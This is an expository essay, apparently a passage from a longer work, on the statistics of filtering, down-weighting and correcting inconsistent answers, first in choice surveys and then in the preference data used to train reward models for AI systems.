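A filter based on agreement removes noise and keeps systematic mistakes, so it raises their share of the data. Suppose that a person always answers 10% of questions wrongly and has a noise rate of 20% on the rest. The analyst asks every question $m$ times and keeps it only if all the answers agree. The share of wrong answers among the retained questions is

$$\frac{0.1+0.9\times0.2^m}{0.1+0.9\,(0.8^m+0.2^m)}.$$

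The table compares this filter with taking the majority answer to every question and breaking ties at random.

| Answers per question | Questions kept by the filter | Wrong among those | Wrong majority answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 28% |
| 3 | 57% | 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 10 | 20% | 51% | 12% |

Discarding questions with inconsistent answers helps at first because it removes noise faster than it removes correct answers. With ten answers per question, almost no noise is left, but the filter keeps every systematic mistake and only about 11% of the questions that the person usually gets right. Half of the retained answers are then wrong, even though the person answered each retained question the same way all ten times.

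The type of error matters because more data can overcome random errors but may not overcome systematic ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarizes the theory. A learner can reach any desired accuracy despite random flips, as long as the noise rate stays clearly below 50%. If an adversary can choose the errors, in several standard models the share of corrupted data is essentially a lower limit on the error that any learner can guarantee. A person's systematic mistakes can have the same effect if they fit another plausible ranking, as with the smoothie, even though nobody chose them to mislead an analyst. In the example, asking twice and discarding inconsistent answers reduces total errors from 28% to 19% of the data but raises the share of systematic mistakes from 10% to 14%.

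Some mistakes recur often but not always, and they can lead a learner to the wrong rule even when fewer than half of all answers are wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example that amounts to two questions. The first comes up 10% of the time and its answer is wrong with probability 60%. The second comes up 90% of the time and its answer is wrong with probability 48%. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of answers, but a rule that is wrong only about the first question disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that chooses the rule with the fewest disagreements chooses the wrong one.

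Asking each question twice and discarding inconsistent answers lowers error rates that start below 50% and raises those that start above it. Among retained answers, errors on the second question fall from 48% to 46%, but errors on the first rise from 60% to 69%. The average error falls slightly, so the filter looks helpful even though it strengthens the evidence for the wrong answer to the first question.

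### Filtering by fit

Filters based on repeated questions at least compare answers to the same question. Other filters fit a ranking to the data and drop the choices that contradict it, so the retained data always look consistent, whether or not the person has a preference.

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Dropping any one of these choices leaves two that fit a single ranking. Dropping the last gives the ranking A, B, C, dropping the first gives B, C, A, and dropping the second gives C, A, B. The apparent preference depends on which choice the analyst drops, so the consistency of the remaining choices isn't evidence for that preference.

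Such a filter discards few choices even when the answers are random. Someone who flips a coin for each of the three pairs has eight equally likely patterns. Six fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles, which fit a ranking once the filter drops one choice. On average the filter keeps about 92% of her choices, and all the retained choices are consistent.

In larger records, the filter makes a slight lead look decisive. In the earlier record of 300 choices between three snacks, if the analyst drops the 125 choices that contradict A, B, C, that ranking fits the remaining 175 perfectly, while 105 of them contradict C, A, B. If the analyst instead starts from C, A, B and drops the 135 choices that contradict it, that ranking fits the remaining 165 perfectly, while 95 of them contradict A, B, C.

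The error guarantees don't apply to data filtered in this way. They assume that errors occur independently of the ranking the analyst is testing, but this filter removes exactly the choices that conflict with that ranking. Applying the guarantee for error-free answers to the 175 retained choices would ignore the 125 that the filter removed.

Comparing people's answers with a fitted model can still be useful if the analyst has enough other evidence. Khetan and colleagues' method keeps all the labels but gives less weight to unreliable workers. It estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the model, then refits the model with the new weights. This works if each worker labels many examples and the model is flexible enough to learn the correct labels. A worker who often disagrees with an accurate model of image labels is probably careless, but a person who often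 disagrees with a model of preferences may want something different, and giving her less weight would hide a minority's preference.

Analysts can avoid the circularity by testing the ranking on new, unfiltered choices. If the person who chose between the snacks keeps choosing as before, the ranking A, B, C will match about 58% of her new choices and C, A, B about 55%, compared with the 100% fit that the filter produced on the retained data.

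## Dropping inconsistent answers in surveys and in training data for reward models

Researchers who run choice surveys have long argued over whether to delete answers that look irrational. Most of the argument concerns discrete choice experiments, surveys in which each question describes two or more options by the same few attributes and the respondent picks one. Researchers then use these choices to estimate how much each attribute matters to people and what they would pay to improve it, usually with a logit or related model.

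*The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes a survey in which people chose between two screening tests for bowel cancer. The survey described each test using six attributes, including deaths per 1,000 people, complications and the preparation required. Each attribute had three possible levels. The researchers wrote 32 questions, split them into four sets of eight and gave each participant one set.

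### Checks for irrational answers

Each participant also answered a ninth question in which one test was at least as good as the other on every attribute. A participant who chooses the worse test, called the dominated option, fails the check. Another common check is to repeat a question. The survey in *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* used both checks. It repeated its fifth question as the second-to-last and offered a clearly superior test in the last. Some researchers also look for people who always choose by one attribute, such as waiting time. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting* counts people as doing so only if they also rank that attribute as the most important.

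Analysts differ in how they treat respondents who fail a consistency check. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, describe a 2004 Danish survey about travel time and cost. One of its nine questions contained a dominated option, and the analysts threw out all nine answers from anyone who chose it.

Most analysts leave the check question out of the estimation, even for people who pass. Bliemer and colleagues explain that keeping it can distort the results because nearly everyone picks the better option, and a logit model can reproduce this only by making utility differences larger than the other questions suggest. They propose a model in which noise shrinks as one option comes closer to dominating the rest, so analysts can keep every question. The problem is common because dominated options also get into surveys by accident. With two options and three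 attributes with three levels each, 56% of all possible questions contain one.

### Good reasons for failing

The influential paper *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (Lancsar and Louviere, 2006) argues that deletion can remove valid preferences, because some answers labelled irrational are not actually irrational. Deletion can also bias the sample if people who fail rationality tests differ from those who pass, and having less data makes the estimates less precise. Lancsar and Louviere don't claim that every answer is rational, but they think random utility models may be able to handle the ones that look odd.

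Rezaei and Patterson (2015), in *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, explain how a sensible answer can fail a consistency test. If a survey says nothing about quality, a respondent may take a higher price as a sign of it. When two options differ only in price, the researcher then considers the more expensive one dominated, but the respondent does not. Someone who always chooses by one attribute may also just care about it far more than the others, a preference that a utility function can represent.

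Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, found both patterns when they asked people to think aloud while answering a choice survey. Some respondents failed the usual checks for rationality although their remarks made sense. People who chose a seemingly worse option had often inferred something that the question didn't state, and some assumed that more expensive tests would be of higher quality. Those who stuck to one attribute did so because they valued it very highly, not to save effort. Remarks made during a choice are better evidence than reasons given afterwards, though people may reason more carefully than usual when somebody is listening.

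Answering a repeated question differently is even weaker evidence of irrationality because, as *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes, it doesn't violate random utility theory. At a noise rate of 20%, a filter based on one repeated question would remove about a third of the people who behave exactly as the theory assumes.

### Removing inattentive respondents

Deleting answers is easiest to justify when respondents don't read the questions. Their answers don't reflect their preferences, and including them biases the estimates from a standard logit model. Suppose 10% of respondents click at random, while everyone else chooses the better option 80% of the time on one question and 99% of the time on another. The observed shares are then 77% and 94%. A logit model fitted to all respondents estimates the two utility differences as 1.2 and 2.8, but the attentive respondents' differences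 are 1.4 and 4.6. The model still ranks every option correctly, but it makes the stronger preference look 2.3 times as large as the weaker one instead of 3.3 times, which also distorts estimates of what people would pay.

The two common checks differ greatly in how well they identify random clickers. Suppose that attentive respondents choose a dominated option 2% of the time and have a noise rate of 10% on an ordinary question. The dominance check then removes about 7% of the sample, and three-quarters of those removed are random clickers. A repeated question removes 21%, of whom only a quarter are random clickers. Each check misses half of the random clickers, who pass by luck.

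A dominated option is therefore the better test of attention, as long as respondents agree about which option is worse. They would be less likely to agree on a question where the better option costs more than on one where it is safer and needs less preparation. Bliemer and colleagues warn that an absurdly easy question may lead people to take the rest of the survey less seriously, so it probably belongs at the end.

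### Estimates with and without exclusions

In many surveys, excluding people who give inconsistent answers changes the results little. *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications* reports a survey with 161 responses, of which 91% passed a dominance check and 77% passed a repeated-question check. Excluding those who failed the dominance check didn't change the estimates, while excluding those who failed the repeated-question check made the estimates less precise but didn't change their relative size. The researchers kept everyone, citing doubts about whether such tests detect irrationality.

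One would expect this if most people who fail a repeated question do so by chance, because removing people at random only makes the estimates less precise. The first comparison is weaker evidence, since removing about 15 people could hardly have changed the estimates much.

*Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* reports that between 3% and 8% of students in four health professions chose a dominated option. The researchers kept these students in the analysis because their choices might reflect legitimate decision rules. One nursing student always chose the clinic with the best infrastructure and equipment, and leaving that student out did not change the results for nurses.

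Rezaei and Patterson found larger effects with a stricter test. Suppose a traveler accepts a train that is one level better on comfort and two levels worse on punctuality. She should also accept one that is two levels better on comfort and only one level worse on punctuality. If she refuses it, the test marks her choices as inconsistent. The test works for any number of attributes, but it treats the step from the lowest level to the middle one as equal to the step from the middle to the highest. A person who cares mainly about avoiding the lowest level could fail the test without contradicting herself.

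Inconsistent choices were common in the three surveys examined, especially in the more complex ones. They significantly affected the models' estimates of how much people valued the attributes, and excluding them significantly improved the fit. Removing choices that fit poorly always improves the fit, so the improvement isn't evidence for exclusion. The change in the estimates matters more because it shows that exclusion can affect a study's conclusions, but it doesn't show that the new estimates are closer to people's preferences.

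Recent surveys still include the checks, though researchers have no agreed rule for dealing with failures. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, more than 78% of participants passed a dominance test in each of two practice questions. Half of random clickers would pass such a test, so if random clicking caused all the failures, as many as 44% of participants would have been clicking at random. Misunderstanding probably explains many of the failures, as fewer than half of participants said the tasks were clear.

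Many researchers try to prevent such failures with tutorials and practice questions instead of deleting answers later. *Guidance or Misdirection?* warns that these methods can also change the preferences a survey measures. Practice questions meant to teach people how to weigh attributes can fix their attention on the first attribute levels they see, which shifts the estimates of what they would pay.

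### How people compare the answers of AI systems

Developers of AI systems face the same decision about the comparisons used to train reward models. An annotator reads a request and two answers, then says which answer is better. The reward model gives each answer a score, which is usually treated as the answer's utility in a logit model. The developer then trains the AI system to produce answers with high scores, so errors in the reward model carry over to the system.

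Annotators often contradict themselves. When ten people repeated comparisons after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall. That would imply a noise rate of 20% if every judgment had been a choice between two options and equally noisy. The researchers had already excluded 151 of the 972 original judgments because they were incomplete or because the annotators had failed attention checks or behaved abnormally.

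Many comparisons also have no clear winner. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref dataset, which has four annotations per comparison, and 26% of the annotations in the subset it analyzes are ties. To imitate ordinary data collection, the paper trains on one randomly drawn annotation per comparison and ignores ties. Developers typically have only one annotation per comparison, so they can't check consistency directly and have to guess which labels are doubtful.

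### Unanimous comparisons against all comparisons

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging in social conversation, reports a rare test of a filter on real disagreement between annotators. Three annotators judged each answer pair, all drawn from real use. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on three versions of the data. One kind scored each answer separately, and the other compared the two answers directly. They tested each model on all pairs, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each, and again on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The table shows how often the models picked the annotators' choice.

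| Training data | Separate scores: all pairs / unanimous pairs | Direct comparison: all pairs / unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% / 66.8% | 59.1% / 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% / 70.9% | 60.6% / 72.9% |
| All pairs, one random label each | 60.2% / 71.0% | 60.7% / 72.5% |
| All pairs, all three labels | 58.9% / 70.6% | 61.5% / 72.1% |

Filtering made almost no difference on either test. The filtered training set was smaller, however, so each unanimous pair may have been more useful for training than an average pair. If the models did no better than chance on the pairs that divided the annotators, the figures imply that about half of the pairs were unanimous. Training on unanimous pairs would then have matched training on one random label per pair, with about half as many pairs. But finding the unanimous pairs took three annotations for every pair in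 the full set, while the random labels could have come from a single annotator per pair. The unfiltered approach could therefore have reached about the same accuracy with a third of the annotations.

The researchers conclude that testing on unanimous pairs is essential, because tests on all pairs are too noisy to show that training helped. That is a good reason to report the result on unanimous pairs, but not to report it alone. Training raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on unanimous pairs and by at most 2.4 points on all pairs, so a developer who saw only the first figure would overestimate how much the model had improved at predicting what users prefer.

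*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) compares training sets of equal size for a model that evaluates other systems' answers. For instance, its developers compared 20,000 examples selected by a reward model with 20,000 picked at random, measuring accuracy on held-out data. The selected examples were much better for some datasets and only slightly better for others, so the developers decided dataset by dataset whether to filter. But the reward model selected examples by its own scores, not by whether people had judged them consistently.

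*CharacterFlywheel* filtered by human agreement and tested on unfiltered pairs, but didn't equalize the amount of training data. Selene Mini's developers equalized the amount but didn't filter by human agreement. A trial that did all three would show whether consistent comparisons are more useful for training than others, and for which questions.

### Dropping, down-weighting and correcting

When each comparison has only one label, a developer can drop the doubtful labels, give them less weight, or keep them and correct the training loss for the errors they are likely to contain. (The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels.)

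Dropping inconsistent answers requires a threshold. *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies labels from a chatbot's own users, some of whom are attentive and some casual. It estimates each user's attentiveness and keeps only the users above a threshold. A low threshold lets in careless labels, a high one leaves too little data, and the best choice depends on the mix of users. The method can't tell attentive users from casual ones when the two answers they compare are almost equally good, because both groups then behave alike. Including a much worse answer makes them easy to tell apart, but the weak answers can hinder the training itself.

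A developer can also use a model to identify labels that may be wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a filter that uses two reward models to determine which labels to keep and which to flip. When people checked the results, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. For an older reward model used alone, the figures were 69% and 57%. A poor filter can therefore turn many correct labels into wrong ones.

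*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, a method that drops labels during training. It compares each label with the model's current predictions for similar answers and ignores a fixed fraction of labels, the ones that differ most from those predictions. The best fraction to ignore was close to the share of labels that were wrong, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The paper also proves an upper limit on the model's error, but the limit applies to the retained labels, so it may not hold for the kinds of answers whose labels SelectiveRM tends to discard.

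*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each annotator's contribution to the loss by a score for how consistent she is over time, across framings and across the order in which she sees the answers. One version of the score averages these three measures. Another uses the lowest, so that failing any one of them counts heavily. A careful annotator who makes the same mistake every time would get full weight under both versions.

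### Correcting for uneven noise

The third treatment needs a theory of what wrong labels do to the loss. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, provide one for labels that rate a single answer as good or bad. Let $\rho(x)$ be the chance that answer $x$ gets the wrong label, $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ the loss measured against the right label and $\ell_{\text{noisy}}$ the loss measured against the wrong one. They prove that the expected training loss is

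$$E[\ell_{\text{clean}}]+E\bigl[\rho(x)\,(\ell_{\text{noisy}}-\ell_{\text{clean}})\bigr].$$

The second term is the bias. It arises, for example, with the standard loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose that two answers are equally good, but annotators mislabel the first 5% of the time and the second 40% of the time, perhaps because its merits are harder to see. The expected loss is then lowest when the model gives "good" a probability of 95% for the first answer and 60% for the second. The corresponding scores are 2.9 and 0.4, so an AI system trained on them would learn to favor answers whose quality is easy to recognize.

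If annotators mislabeled both answers equally often, both scores would shrink by the same amount and the answers would remain tied, so uneven noise is a different problem from a high average noise rate. Pan and colleagues say that noisy examples push the model toward the wrong labels. In expectation, this happens only when the noise rate exceeds 50%. Below that, the score moves toward the middle. But an answer usually has only one label, and a flexible model can memorize that label even if it is wrong.

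The correction changes the loss so that the errors cancel on average. If wrong labels are equally likely in both directions, the corrected loss for a recorded label $r$ is

$$\tilde\ell(r)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(r)-\rho\,\ell(\text{opposite of }r)}{1-2\rho}.$$

At a noise rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 4/3 of the loss against the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss against its opposite. Averaged over right and wrong labels, it equals the loss against the right label. But the correction increases variance, because the multipliers grow with the noise rate. At 45%, they are 5.5 and 4.5, so a few labels can change the estimate substantially.

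Pan and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if the noise rate of every answer is known. The noisy labels alone aren't generally enough to determine these rates, so *CleanRM* estimates them by also using a small set of labels known to be right. It looks for noise rates that would make the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. If experts supply the clean labels, the method recovers the experts' judgments.

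### A loss that tolerates uneven noise

Another approach avoids estimating noise rates. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, learn rewards from comparisons of two runs of a simulated task, such as landing a spacecraft. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the total rewards that the model gives the two runs, and let $y$ be 1 if the expert prefers the first run and −1 if she prefers the second. Their loss for one comparison is

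$$L=1-y\tanh\bigl(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\bigr).$$

When $\alpha$ is very large, the loss is 0 if the model agrees with the expert and 2 if it doesn't, so minimizing it amounts to minimum-disagreement estimation. The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to 2. If the label is wrong with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-\eta)L+\eta(2-L)=(1-2\eta)L+2\eta.$$

Under uniform noise, every comparison has the same noise rate $\eta$, so the errors shrink all the losses by the same factor and leave the best reward function unchanged. Under non-uniform noise, the factor varies, and comparisons of very similar runs count for less. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the best reward function still doesn't change if the noise rate is below 50% for every comparison and $\alpha$ grows without limit. Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because its losses for a label and its opposite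 don't add up to a constant.

The argument for non-uniform noise relies on their assumption that some available reward function is right about every comparison. Such a function minimizes each term, whatever the weights. If no such function is available, uneven noise can change the result. Suppose that one reward function is right about only 60% of comparisons and another is right about only the other 40%. Experts err 40% of the time on the first group and 10% of the time on the second. The first function then disagrees with 60% of the labels and the second with 40%, so the learner picks the second, although it is wrong more often. With a uniform noise rate of 20%, the learner would pick the first.

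In three simulated tasks, reward models trained with the new loss did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy. Training uses a finite $\alpha$, so it only approximates the ideal case the theorem describes.

### Results with injected noise

*CleanRM* includes a large comparison of the treatments on three public collections of rated answers. The researchers flipped some of the training labels, with different probabilities for different answers, and tested the models on the original labels. For methods that need clean labels, they left 5% of the training data unflipped. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that each model explained. It is negative if the model did worse than always predicting the average. Co-teaching is an older method that drops labels with a high loss, and MW-Net uses clean labels to learn how much weight to give the others.

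| Treatment of doubtful labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Dropping (Co-teaching) | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Dropping (SelectiveRM) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Down-weighting (MW-Net) | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| Correcting with one noise rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Correcting with a rate for each answer (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

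Every treatment did better than no treatment. Results differed more between the two methods of dropping labels than between dropping and the alternatives, so which labels a method drops matters more than whether it drops or reweights them. Correcting the loss with a single noise rate did worse than dropping labels with SelectiveRM on all three collections. Correcting it with a separate estimated rate for each answer worked best of all the treatments, as the theorem suggests it should when noise is uneven. However, the experiment favored this method because the researchers had built in the kind of noise it estimates.

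The advantage also appeared in AI systems trained with the reward models. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, one system had a safety score of 0.665 after training with the untreated reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy reward models lose when label noise is left untreated. They trained the models on comparisons with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", after replacing a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. They then tested the models on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench. When one answer in a pair is better, three of the seven levels favor the worse answer, so replacing a label reverses the preference only three times in seven.

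| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

When 25% of labels were random, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points. Afsharrad and colleagues still describe the model as matching the baseline. Some of the drop may be variation between training runs. In another experiment, they moved labels up or down by one level, which never reverses a preference. Accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%, with no steady relation to how many labels they moved. The losses when 50% or more of labels were random are too large and too regular to be chance.

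The model performed well considering how much information it lost. By the earlier formula, a comparison is worth about a quarter as much when half of the labels are random. Large datasets can tolerate such losses because each extra comparison adds less than the one before. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the amount a system can improve using a reward model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training is allowed to change the system enough to use them. The relationship has the same form with and without noise. If it holds exactly, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 reduces the improvement by only about 3%, and cutting them to 30,000 reduces it by about 10%.

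For a large dataset, then, losing data is a weak argument against filtering. A stronger argument is that filtering can change which people and questions the data represent. The scaling law doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the choice of comparisons is unrelated to how good the answers are.

### Artificial noise and real disagreement

Nearly all of these results come from experiments with artificial noise, in which the experimenter flips some of the labels. The experimenter knows which labels were flipped, and the flips don't reflect anyone's opinion. A model counts as successful if it recovers the original labels, even if some of those were mistakes.

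Before their experiments with SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of labels in the three datasets they went on to use, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The software flags labels that are unlikely according to a fitted model, and no person checked them. A rate near 50% might mean that the labels are almost random, that the model can't predict them, or that people want different things. Results from the three datasets used in the experiments don't show what would happen if a developer dropped the flagged labels from HH-RLHF or SHP.

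An example in *CleanRM* shows how easily a difference of opinion can be mistaken for noise. It compares two answers, one offering practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. Pan and colleagues assume that practical help is the true preference and treat an annotator who values reassurance as a source of wrong labels. They acknowledge that neither criterion is better for everyone, but a filter or correction that worked perfectly would still train the reward model as if everyone preferred practical help.

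*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests dividing the variation in people's judgments of a pair of answers into a part due to inconsistency and a part due to differing preferences. If an annotator changes her choice when she sees the same pair again, or sees it in another order, her disagreement with others may be noise. If she keeps preferring reassurance while a colleague keeps preferring practical help, dropping the pair for lack of agreement would discard two consistent preferences. Distinguishing these cases requires asking the same annotators again, so it can't be done with a dataset that has only one label per comparison.
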